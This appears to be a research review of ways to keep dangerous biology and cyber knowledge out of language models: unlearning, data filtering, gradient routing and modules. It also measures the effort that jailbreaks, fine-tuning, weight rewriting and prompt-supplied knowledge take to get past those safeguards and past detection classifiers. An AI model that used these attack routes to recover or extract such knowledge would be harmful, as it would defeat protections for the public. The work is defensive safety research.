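Nearly all of the biology score returned after 200 steps of fine-tuning with eight examples each, so the removal had not deleted the knowledge. Training on Wikipedia articles restored the original scores of models treated with RMU or another method, ELM. K-FADE resisted that training better than the other methods, but not training on papers closer to the forgotten subject. McKinney and colleagues say their method can't protect a model whose weights an attacker has.

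On a hosted model, however, the developer can save the change that K-FADE made and add it again after a customer's fine-tuning:

final weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights).

This takes one addition per weight and no further training. It lowered the biology score again even after fine-tuning on the dangerous texts themselves, and it worked much better with K-FADE than with RMU or ELM. That gives suppression an advantage over probes, which developers generally have to retrain for each fine-tuned version.

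The method relies on the fine-tuned weights staying close enough to the original ones for the old correction to fit. A 200-step attack may not move them far, but a large customer could train for much longer. An attacker who knew about the correction might also choose training data to counteract it, which would be a harder test than the fixed sets of text McKinney and colleagues used. Even if the correction holds, the knowledge is still in the weights, so the developer also has to stop customers from drawing it out with jailbreaks.

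### Copying the behaviour into a new network

An approach that takes more compute is to train a new network through distillation, in which the new network (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues proposed using a teacher that has gone through unlearning and no longer expresses the dangerous knowledge. They reasoned that the student should never acquire that knowledge, because training on outputs passes on the teacher's behaviour but not the hidden abilities in its weights.

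A finding by Siddiqui et al. suggests why this might work. They could predict an unlearned model's resistance to relearning partly from the distance between its weights and the original ones. RMU changes the weights in only three layers of Zephyr-7B, whereas a student that starts from random weights has none of the original ones.

The drawback is the amount of computing required, because training a student from scratch is much like training a new model. Lee and colleagues therefore start from a copy of the unlearned model and partly scramble its weights with random noise. More noise makes the result more robust but leaves the student more to relearn. At the strongest setting, they matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computing that retraining would take.

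That saving is modest, and a developer willing to do that much training might prefer to filter the data and start again. Distillation makes more sense if the developer can't reliably find all the dangerous text in its training data, because unlearning needs only a sample of it. The figure comes from small models and artificial language and arithmetic tasks, though Lee and colleagues also report gains on WMDP. The approach also assumes that the teacher's outputs contain nothing useful about the dangerous subjects. If the unlearning missed a subject, the student will learn it along with everything else.

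### Trying to block later learning

Even complete deletion doesn't stop an attacker from teaching the model the subject afterwards. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, showed this with invented facts that a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, had never seen. They applied RMU as a precaution and then trained the model on facts about the same invented people. Its extraction strength, which measures how much of the end of each answer the model predicts correctly, rose from 3.2 to 25.7 percent.

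They propose to make such learning harder by weakening the gradient, which training uses at each step to adjust every weight so that the error falls. In many language models, part of the gradient passes through gates, units that control how much of a layer's activity goes on to the next. A gate with input u outputs φ(u) = u/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and its weights receive a gradient proportional to the slope φ′(u). The slope is 0.5 when u is 0, about −0.05 when u is −4 and about −0.001 when u is −9. If the developer pushes a gate's input far enough below zero on dangerous text, training on that text will hardly change the gate's weights.

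To choose the gates, Li, Wang and colleagues briefly train a disposable copy of the model on sample texts from the forbidden subject and see which gate inputs rise most. They discard the copy, return to the original model and train it with the loss

suppression loss + λₛ × average of max(0, u − τ)² + λᵣ × retain loss.

The middle term penalises any selected gate whose input on forbidden text is above a negative threshold τ. In the more detailed analyses, τ was −4 or −9, depending on the model. The other two terms suppress dangerous answers and preserve ordinary performance, much as earlier methods do.

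The WMDP test used half of the dangerous texts for the defence and the other half for the attack. After 125 training steps of 16 examples each, the sealed Zephyr-7B scored 34.1 percent in biology and 30.2 percent in cybersecurity, compared with 65.4 and 43.8 percent for the unprotected model. Plain RMU, another defence in the same test, scored 34.8 percent in biology, only 0.7 points worse than the sealed model.

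That result for RMU is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Łucki and colleagues had raised an RMU version of the same model to 61.6 percent with ten harmless examples, and McKinney and colleagues restored nearly all of its score in 200 steps. Li, Wang and colleagues trained their own RMU model, which may have been harder to undo. But their attack also changed the weights less at each step than McKinney and colleagues' did, and an attack too weak to undo RMU is a poor test of whether sealing is any better. They also did not report an attack designed to reopen the sealed gates, which someone with the weights could try.

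In their tests with invented people, adding sealing lowered the highest score an attacker reached without ruining Llama-3.2-1B from 50.1 to 27.9 percent. On Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model they tested, the outcome depended on whether the developer had guessed the attacker's data. After five passes through the data, the score was 45.1 percent when both used the same facts, compared with 90.9 percent for the unprotected model. When they used different facts about the same people, it was 92.9 percent, slightly higher than with no defence. The attack on this model also used larger updates than the attacks on the smaller Qwen models, so the model's size may not explain these results.

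There is also reason to doubt that the method works mainly by blocking learning. In Qwen3.5-2B, sealing reduced the slopes of the selected gates by only about 23 percent on the attacker's texts, far from closing them. Over the whole attack, the sealed model's score rose from 3.4 to 5.4 percent, while the unprotected model's rose from 6.0 to 6.9 percent. The sealed model gained more than twice as much from the training and ended lower only because it started lower. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't show slower learning. Each result also comes from a single training run.

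## Whether knowledge kept out of training stays out

The methods covered so far change a finished model, which has usually already been trained on the dangerous text. A developer can instead keep that text out of pretraining, so that the model never learns from it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on models with 6.9 billion parameters, when other public studies of filtering had used models with at most about two billion.

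### Filtering out the dangerous text

The main body of training data held about 410 million web documents, too many for people to read, so O'Brien and colleagues filtered them automatically in two stages. They first took research papers that the makers of WMDP had marked as close to dangerous biology and had a language model extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing, which produced a list of 6,178 terms. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms, about 91 percent of the total, stayed in the training data. The researchers then used a small classifier to select which of the remaining documents to remove.

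Filtering training data is easier than detecting misuse, although both depend on recognising harmful text and this pipeline resembles the cascades that guard hosted models. Few people write web pages to get past a training filter, and the developer can tolerate wrongly flagging a lot of harmless text. On a labelled test set, the list of terms caught 98 percent of the dangerous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were dangerous. Over a third of the test set was dangerous text, which is much rarer on the web, so false alarms must have made up an even larger share of flagged documents in the real data.

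O'Brien and colleagues compared two main versions of the filter. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document the list flags, which was 8.4 percent of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4 percent in a shorter final phase on higher-quality text. The weak filter does the same in the main phase but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it removed only 5 percent. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones trained on some harmless text more than once.

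The table gives results in percent. Guessing would score 25 on either biology test. The multiple-choice test uses the reduced set of 868 questions. In the test without options, the researchers never show the model the four answers together, and they check which one it assigns the highest probability. General knowledge is the average score on four standard tests.

| Training data | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, without options | General knowledge |
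|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.0 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |

Filtering brought the model's score close to chance on the test without answer options, with no visible damage to its general knowledge. On the multiple-choice test, the filtered models kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. Some of that remaining advantage may come from test-taking skill, and some from ordinary biology that the filters rightly left in the training data.

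The unfiltered model had limited knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it could answer about half of the full set of biology questions, and used the rest of their computing power for the filtering experiments. A current commercial model has far more knowledge, so a filter for one would have to remove much more to reach the same scores.

### Teaching the subject to a filtered model

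O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models. They fine-tuned each one twice through 24,453 papers on the forbidden subjects, the same collection the WMDP questions came from. This is the attack described earlier, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. For comparison, they also attacked the unfiltered model after adding circuit breakers, the rerouting method of Zou and colleagues.

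The model with circuit breakers returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of the training. The filtered models also improved but were still behind the unfiltered model at the end. O'Brien and colleagues count this as success because they define tamper resistance as staying below the unfiltered model. In a post for EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that led the work, they distinguish resistance from robustness and say they don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited good data.

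Fine-tuning the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the subject gave a clearer result. The filtered models' biology scores did not change, while the circuit breakers soon stopped working. The filtered models therefore passed this test for hidden knowledge, which models treated with RMU or ELM had failed.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked a filtered model by altering its activations while it was running. The attack did better than expected. The model's multiple-choice score rose considerably, but its score without the options did not, so they suspect that the attack improved its test-taking rather than its knowledge of biology.

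O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred can run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be data, because an attacker has to find or write good texts on the forbidden subject, which could take expert help and tens of thousands of dollars. An additional experiment gives this some support, because fine-tuning on 80,000 of the most suspicious documents the filter had caught taught the models less than the same amount of text from the research papers. An attacker who only collects web pages on the subject may therefore make slow progress. But the papers in the main attack were also published research, and O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody understands well how the effort of building such a collection relates to its effect.

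Filtering also seems to suit some capabilities better than others. In experiments by other researchers, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into toxic answers than models trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. Hacking falls somewhere between the two, and *Deep Ignorance*, which covered only biology, did not test it. Hacking requires some specialised facts, but much of it consists of programming and careful reading of code, which no developer would filter out.

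### Putting the missing knowledge in the prompt

Someone who wants help from a filtered model can paste the missing information into the prompt, or let the model search for it, instead of retraining the model. To measure how much this helps, O'Brien and colleagues took summaries of 1,000 of the forbidden papers and had another language model write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the summary.

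The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summaries, but came close to the unfiltered model when given them. Filtering had left the models unable to recall the subject, but they could still use information about it that they were given to read.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. For someone with a complete and correct protocol, the model is mainly useful for explaining the difficult parts. For someone who doesn't know what to look for, a filtered model is less useful than an unfiltered one, unless it can search the web and the information is online. The summaries in the experiment always contained the answer, so the experiment shows the best case for the attacker. Real searches also return irrelevant and contradictory material, and a model trained without a subject may be bad at identifying the correct source.

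A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing knowledge if someone puts it in the prompt. Filtered models with circuit breakers did badly on questions about that knowledge even when the prompt included summaries of it, but none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the answer. So for an open-weight model, filtering means an attacker has to supply the knowledge, but it can't stop the model from using it.

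The same weakness could be useful on a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive research only for vetted users. This would be simpler than keeping two models. However, users could still paste in their own documents, so the developer would also need to monitor prompts.

### Gradient routing

Filtering has two practical drawbacks. A developer who wants to offer virology knowledge to some users and cybersecurity knowledge to others has to train a separate model for each combination. And a model still learns from dangerous documents that the filter misses, just as it would have without a filter.

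Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way round both. The model reads the dangerous text during pretraining, but what it learns goes into a part of the network that the developer can later delete. In ordinary training, every text changes every weight a little. Gradient routing multiplies each change by a mask:

new weight = old weight − step size × mask × gradient.

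The mask depends on both the weight and the text. If it is 1, the weight learns from the text as usual, and if it is 0, the weight stays as it was. The procedure has three steps:

1. Add some extra units to the network before training.
2. Train on everything, but set the masks so that dangerous text changes mainly the extra units.
3. Delete the extra units, then fine-tune briefly on harmless text to repair any damage.

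Suppose the right output for a virology text is 1 and the model's output is a + b, where a is a general weight and b is a removable one. Both start at 0, and each update moves a weight by half of the remaining error. In ordinary training, one update moves both weights to 0.5, which makes the output correct, but deleting b would still leave an output of 0.5. With routing, b moves to 0.5 and then to 0.75 while a stays at 0, so deleting b removes everything the model has learned.

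If the next virology text has no label, both weights can change. The remaining error is 0.25, so a moves by 0.125. A model trained on filtered data has no b to start from, so its error on the same text is 1 and a moves to 0.5. This is roughly how Cloud and colleagues explain an effect they call absorption. Once part of the network handles a subject, it reduces the error on related unlabelled texts, so the rest of the network learns less from them.

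The researchers first tested routing on a tiny model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove what it learned from stories that mention trees or forests. When some of these stories were unlabeled, routing removed more of that knowledge than filtering did, but the model got worse at other stories. They then trained a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed only 20 common tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA". Deleting the extra units damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text as badly as its predictions of hazardous biology. The researchers then briefly repaired the model and retrained it on two hazardous papers. Compared with before the deletion, it now typically gave the correct next token about 17 percent less probability in hazardous biology and about 3 percent less in ordinary text. The removal was therefore real but modest, and retraining on only two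 papers is a very weak attack.

### SGTM: a stricter mask

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme. The original version blocks the error signal as it travels back through the network, which also distorts what other weights learn and still lets some dangerous text affect the general weights. Their version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), calculates all the gradients normally and then sets those of the general weights to zero. It treats three kinds of text differently:

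- On text labelled as dangerous, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the removable weights change.
- On text labelled as harmless, the removable weights are off, so the general weights learn to work without them.
- On text without a reliable label, training proceeds as usual.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they set aside 64 of 4,096 processing units and one of 32 attention heads (components that combine information from different tokens) for biology. They then deleted these parts and fine-tuned the model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything.

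That took the SGTM model 350 steps, or 92 million tokens of biology. A model trained without the biology articles took 325 steps, and one trained without the medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles as well took 350. A model treated with RMU took 50. The original training data included about 137 million tokens of Wikipedia's biology articles, so the SGTM model had to train on about two-thirds as much biology as the ordinary model originally had, and the RMU model on about a tenth as much. This is what one would expect if SGTM had removed the knowledge and RMU had hidden it.

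The SGTM model was also slightly worse at everything else, as if it had been trained with 5 or 6 percent less computation, and that alone might make it relearn more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues attacked filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general ability matched the SGTM model's. In the later stages of the attack, SGTM did no better than the weaker of the two filters.

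They also measured absorption, using a smaller model trained on stories in English and Spanish, from which they tried to remove the Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the model read about 144 million tokens of Spanish with no mask in place. After the deletion, it knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from about one million tokens, so the general weights had retained the equivalent of less than 1 percent of the unlabelled text. Dangerous biology is harder to separate from ordinary biology than Spanish is from English, because the two kinds of biology overlap.

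### GRAM: one module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended routing to several subjects at once. Most of them work at AE Studio, a software company, and they collaborated with researchers at Anthropic. Their method is called Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM). In every layer, it adds a small module for each sensitive subject beside the main block of units:

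output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + …

Here h is the input to that part of the layer, E₁ is the main block, and E₂, E₃ and so on are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, a virology text switches on the virology module, which always learns from it. The general weights learn from only some of the virology texts, half in the main experiment. On general text, a random module is sometimes on, so that the model learns to work with or without it.

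Letting the general weights learn from sensitive text more often makes the model better at the subject but makes the removal less complete. Roland and colleagues tested different settings on a small model trained on children's stories, with certain topics standing in for dangerous subjects. They scored each model by how much of an ordinary model's training it took to predict the same text equally well. A score of 0.5 matches the ordinary model halfway through training, and 1 matches it fully trained. When the general weights never learned from those topics, the model scored 0.88 on a topic with its module on and 0.69 with it off. When they always did, the scores were 1.04 and 0.89.

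The main experiment used models with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a less common programming language that stood in for specialised software. The training data contained about 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million on each subject (0.25 percent of the total). With a subject's module off, GRAM was about as bad at that subject as a model trained on filtered data. With the module on, it was about as good as a model whose training data included the subject. GRAM produced five combinations of subjects from one training run, while filtering required five runs. Roland and colleagues got similar results at seven model sizes, up to five billion weights.

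They then fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each subject it was supposed to lack. GRAM and the filtered models resisted relearning about equally well. They also tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible tokens when it reads forbidden text. Fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect, bringing the model close to the ordinary one. On the children's stories, where Roland and colleagues give exact scores, fine-tuning raised MaxEnt from 0.84 to 0.98, GRAM from 0.77 to 0.86 and filtering from 0.78 to 0.87.

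This was a light attack. Half a million tokens is about 1 percent of what the ordinary model was trained on for each subject, and the longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used 600 times as many, though on larger models. The attack was enough to expose hidden knowledge, as intended, but it doesn't show how well GRAM would resist someone with a large collection of papers. Roland and colleagues say that even filtered models would partly recover under a heavier attack.

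GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when labels were missing. In a test using models with 400 million weights, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data. The filtered model had to treat all unlabelled text as general, and it scored 0.85 on the subjects it was meant to lack. GRAM let every module learn from the unlabelled text and scored 0.60 on those subjects once the modules were removed. Its general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99.

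However, the missing half of the labels was chosen at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of document every time, such as lecture transcripts if it learned from research papers. A module that never trained on a labelled transcript may absorb transcripts less well. In a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Roland and colleagues list errors of this kind among the open questions, along with how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions. They call the research preliminary and say that Anthropic has not applied it to its production models. They also measured only how well the models predict text, which doesn't show whether a model that predicts cybersecurity papers badly could still break into a computer.

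A simpler method did about as well when all the labels were correct. It trains a model on filtered data and then teaches each sensitive subject to a small add-on. Unlike GRAM's modules, the add-ons interfered with one another when several were on at once. The method depends on labels as much as filtering does, and like filtering, it scored 0.85 when half of them were missing.

For a hosted service, GRAM is a working version of the removable modules that Wybitul described only in theory. A developer could switch on the virology module for a vetted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. Before releasing the weights openly, the developer would delete the modules. A developer who keeps them for vetted users still has to guard them, because a thief who copies the whole model gets the modules too.

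### Whether absence guarantees slow recovery

Filtering, SGTM and GRAM all rest on the idea that a model without the knowledge will be slow to acquire it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) challenges that idea with a proof and an experiment. The proof concerns the strict definition of removal that Deeb and Roger used, which requires zero mutual information between the model and the right answer. It shows that a model can meet such a definition and still learn the answer in one step.

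Their example is small enough to work through. The input x is either 1 or −1, the right answer is x itself, and the model outputs a × b × x. The error is ½(ab − 1)². Compare two versions of the model:

- If a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always 0. The gradient for a is (ab − 1) × b, or −1, so one step of size 1 raises a to 1 and the model is right every time.
- If a = 0 and b = 0, the output is also always 0. Both gradients are now 0, so this kind of training never changes anything.

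Neither version's output contains any information about the answer, but one version learns it immediately and the other never does, because their weights are arranged differently. With b = 1, the model already has a useful connection and lacks only the last piece, much as a model that knows general biology is well prepared to learn virology.

The proof extends this to larger networks. Many different sets of weights can make a network compute exactly the same thing, much as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12. Training can proceed faster from some of these sets than from others, and an attacker who has the weights can rewrite them before starting. Because the rewriting leaves the amount of information unchanged, any guarantee based on information alone has to hold for the version that learns fastest:

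guaranteed number of steps ≤ smallest number of steps over all rewritings.

The small example shows that this number can be one, so zero information alone guarantees nothing. It doesn't show that filtered models usually recover quickly, and Rosati and colleagues write that filtering and unlearning may still slow an attacker down.

They used O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model and the one with the strong filter. They rewrote each model's weights without changing its answers, a step that takes almost no computing. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,173 of the WMDP biology questions and kept another 100 for testing. Each run had 293 updates, and they repeated it three times with the questions in a different order. The table gives average accuracy in percent and the median number of updates before accuracy on the training questions first reached 60 percent.

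| Model | Weights | Training questions | Held-out questions | Updates to reach 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | As released | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered | Rewritten to learn slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |
| Filtered | As released | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered | Rewritten to learn quickly | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |

The rewriting eliminated the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on the training questions. It reduced the gap from 14.7 points to 6 on the held-out questions, which better measure what a model has learned about the subject. With only 100 questions and three runs, the remaining six-question difference could be chance or a real advantage that filtering still provides.

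Rosati and colleagues conclude that the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* was "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the way the model's weights happened to be arranged. Their experiment is too limited to support that, because it compared a filtered model rewritten to learn quickly with an unfiltered model as released. By their own argument, an attacker would rewrite either model, so the fair comparison is between the fastest-learning version of each. They did not report a faster version of the unfiltered model. If the same rewriting speeds up that model too, the filtered model may again be the slower learner.

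The attack also differed from the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Rosati and colleagues trained the models on exam questions, not research papers, and used the full set of questions, including those a model can answer without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the full set right, about the same as the filtered model's score on the held-out questions before any rewriting. Some of what the models learned in 293 updates may have been how to take this test. The gap that O'Brien and colleagues reported persisted over 10,000 steps, about 34 times as many, and nobody has published a test of the rewriting in that range.

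The experiment does weaken recovery speed as evidence of what a model knows. Rosati and colleagues made the unfiltered model, which had read all the dangerous text, learn more slowly than the filtered one, so by speed alone it would have seemed to know less. In one run with a much smaller model that had gone through unlearning, rewriting the weights cut recovery from 280 steps to 25. The step counts for SGTM and RMU are open to the same doubt, because Shilov and colleagues attacked each model as it came out of training, without rewriting its weights first. A developer who reports that a safeguard survives a certain number of steps should therefore say whether the attacker was allowed to rewrite the weights beforehand.

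The Wikipedia test is harder to explain away. Rewriting a model changes how fast it learns but adds no knowledge, so the model gives the same answers as before until someone trains it. Training on unrelated articles did not change the filtered models' biology scores, while ten harmless examples had been enough to restore most of an RMU model's score.

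## How much effort it takes to get past detection

Retraining a model does little to get past a detector that runs on the developer's computers, so the attacker has to find a jailbreak. Most public figures on how hard that is come from Anthropic, which designed the tests, paid the testers and graded the results.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

Sharma and colleagues first invited outsiders to break a prototype. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that produced detailed answers to all ten, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing to be practical.

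The researchers then built a lighter version and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. Of these, 86 percent succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4 percent succeeded against Claude with the classifiers. The 4.4 percent figure applies only to this lighter version, while the 3,000 hours of testing were done on the prototype. The automated test was also easier to withstand in one respect, because the prompts were fixed and couldn't be adapted after a refusal.

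In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public contest in which people tried to get the system to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. No one succeeded on all eight in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case. By then, the participants who had passed at least one question had spent about 3,700 hours in total.

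Two features of the contest helped the attackers. They learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone building a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so the attackers could study a fixed target. But the top prize was $20,000, and a state or a criminal group could spend far more.

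The 3,700 hours include the time of everyone who failed, but later tests recorded the time that each successful attacker reported.

### Four designs and 21 serious failures

Cunningham and colleagues ran similar contests against four generations of classifiers, again with eight questions about weapons. They counted it as a serious failure of the classifier if an attack got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half as much detail as a model with no safeguards would give.

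| Safeguards | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per thousand attempts | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade of classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0 |

The four complete attacks on the oldest design took an average of 27 hours each to find, and the one complete attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design, and the only serious failure took 30 hours to find.

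Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Participants in the same kind of programme also found none for the final design, which doesn't show that outside experts would fail too.

The count of zero universal jailbreaks for the final system also depends on how the term is defined. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the work that no tester had yet discovered one. Cunningham and colleagues first define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a domain, but their count of zero means that no attack got answers to all eight questions. In the one serious failure on the final system, the attack got answers to six or seven, which is a majority.

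There were so few failures that chance could explain much of the difference between designs. If the final system had been as easy to beat as the oldest one, it would have had three or four serious failures on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. The evidence is stronger for checking the answer together with the question, which all three newer designs do. Combined, they had 8 serious failures in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the oldest design's rate.

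For the last two designs, Anthropic also replaced half of the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably helped the testers, so the real improvement may be larger than the table suggests. But the rates don't measure how many ideas an attacker has to try. In the last contest, testers made about 114 attempts an hour, or one every half minute, so many must have been small variations on the attempt before.

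### What a disguise costs the attacker

To get a harmful request past a detector, attackers often disguise the request, the answer or both. The guarded model then has to work through the disguise while solving the problem, and it makes more mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, using two attacks that had worked against the oldest design. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 percent normally, 49 percent under one attack and 32.3 percent under the other.

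Guessing would score 25 percent, so Opus kept about half of its advantage over guessing with the milder disguise and a seventh with the stronger one. These losses compound over a long project. If a project needed ten correct answers in a row, each as hard as a GPQA question, even the milder disguise would cut the chance of getting them all from about 5 percent to less than 0.1 percent. A novice would also have trouble telling which answers were wrong.

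But a developer can't rely on this protection, because its strength depends on which disguise the attacker chooses. Based on the gap between 49 and 32 percent, Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers can probably find disguises with smaller drawbacks.

### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests safeguards in partnership with developers, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

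The jailbreaks had become harder to find, though. For one model, an expert using a publicly known weakness needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse. For a model released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new method. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

Progress was very uneven. Breaking one model's safeguards took five hours for requests about biological misuse but only 10 minutes for requests of another kind. Of two recent models from different companies, one took 30 minutes to break and the other roughly ten times as long. More capable models were hardly more robust, with differences in capability accounting for only about a tenth of the variation in how often attacks succeeded. The institute concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much a developer invests in it. The Anthropic results are therefore hard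 to generalise, since they describe one company's best defence in the area where it has worked hardest.

The institute also found that getting past the safeguards took 20 minutes on an open-weight model and five hours on a well-defended hosted one. This comparison favours detection over refusal training, but it doesn't test detection against removing the capability.

Cybersecurity defences may have improved since. In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that experts at the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agent sessions. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

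The same system card describes tests of the biology safeguards in which persistent experts got the model to misbehave, but the classifier monitoring it detected the most serious jailbreaks. OpenAI says the final configuration blocked all the serious biological jailbreaks that these tests had identified and verified, but that doesn't mean nobody could find another.

Six or seven hours of work is a small expense for a group that can hire an expert, and the group needs to pay it only once because a universal jailbreak keeps working until the developer notices. Expert hours may also become a poor measure of difficulty. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which would let an attacker use computing time instead of skilled labour.

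Detection can also fail because of ordinary software bugs outside the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that such bugs could act as jailbreaks, for example if a system is set up so that it doesn't apply the classifier as intended. They therefore recommend testing the whole service from end to end. Disabling a capability relies on fewer parts that can break this way, because the defence is in the weights and works wherever the model runs.

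### A hundred attempts

If a detector blocks 99 percent of independent attempts, someone who makes 100 of them succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Bans lower the odds. If the service closes each account after k flags and the attacker has n accounts, the chance becomes

1 − 0.99ᵏⁿ.

For a single account, the chance of getting past detection at least once is 1 percent with a ban at the first flag and about 3 percent with a ban at the third. To return to 63 percent, the attacker still needs about 100 attempts, which now take 100 accounts with a ban at the first flag or 34 with a ban at the third. How well a ban works therefore depends on how hard the checks on new accounts make it to open that many.

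It is unrealistic to assume that attempts are independent. Someone who repeats a failed idea with small changes will mostly fail again, so the chance of success in 100 attempts may be much lower than 63 percent. For weapons that require many answers, the relevant event is finding a method that works repeatedly.

The last contest gives a rough rate for that event of one serious failure in 198,000 attempts. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 0.05 percent chance of finding such a method in 100 attempts and a 63 percent chance in 198,000. If every attempt set off a flag and the service banned accounts at the third flag, 198,000 attempts would take 66,000 accounts.

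That number is too high, because an attempt can fail without setting off the classifier if the guarded model refuses by itself or gives a useless answer. Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts by anyone who had more than 5 percent of their requests refused by the classifiers, so some testers may have made nearly 20 attempts per flag. At that rate, each account would last for 60 attempts and the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. An expert with a good idea could need far fewer, since the rate is an average over testers of very different ability.

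Few services could ban people at the first flag anyway. OpenAI describes a more gradual process for cybersecurity, in which an automated system, and sometimes a person, reviews an account once it passes a certain level of risk. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account if the concern is serious enough. It calls enforcement against accounts "a coarse tool" because the same behaviour may come from a defender. Bans are also difficult when many people share one account because they use the model through another company's product. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier to each end user, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

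### Failures without an attacker

Detectors also miss harmful requests that differ from their training data, even when nobody has tried hard to hide them. Kramár and colleagues found this with their cyberattack probes for Gemini. One was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. After training on short inputs, it missed 88 percent of the harmful requests in very long ones. Training it on long inputs as well reduced this to 1.3 percent but cost 22 times as much.

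Changing the probe's design solved most of the problem without the extra training, but the chosen probe did worse on other unfamiliar material. It missed 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, and 42 percent of harmful requests that a language model had rewritten to look like a natural part of a story. The model rewrote each request only once. A more elaborate procedure, in which the attacking model learned from its failures, was not significantly better at evading the probe.

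Using a whole language model as the detector helped somewhat but did not guarantee good detection. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14 percent of the attacks spread over several turns and 21 percent of the rewritten requests. The smaller Flash Lite missed 55 percent of the harmful requests in long inputs.

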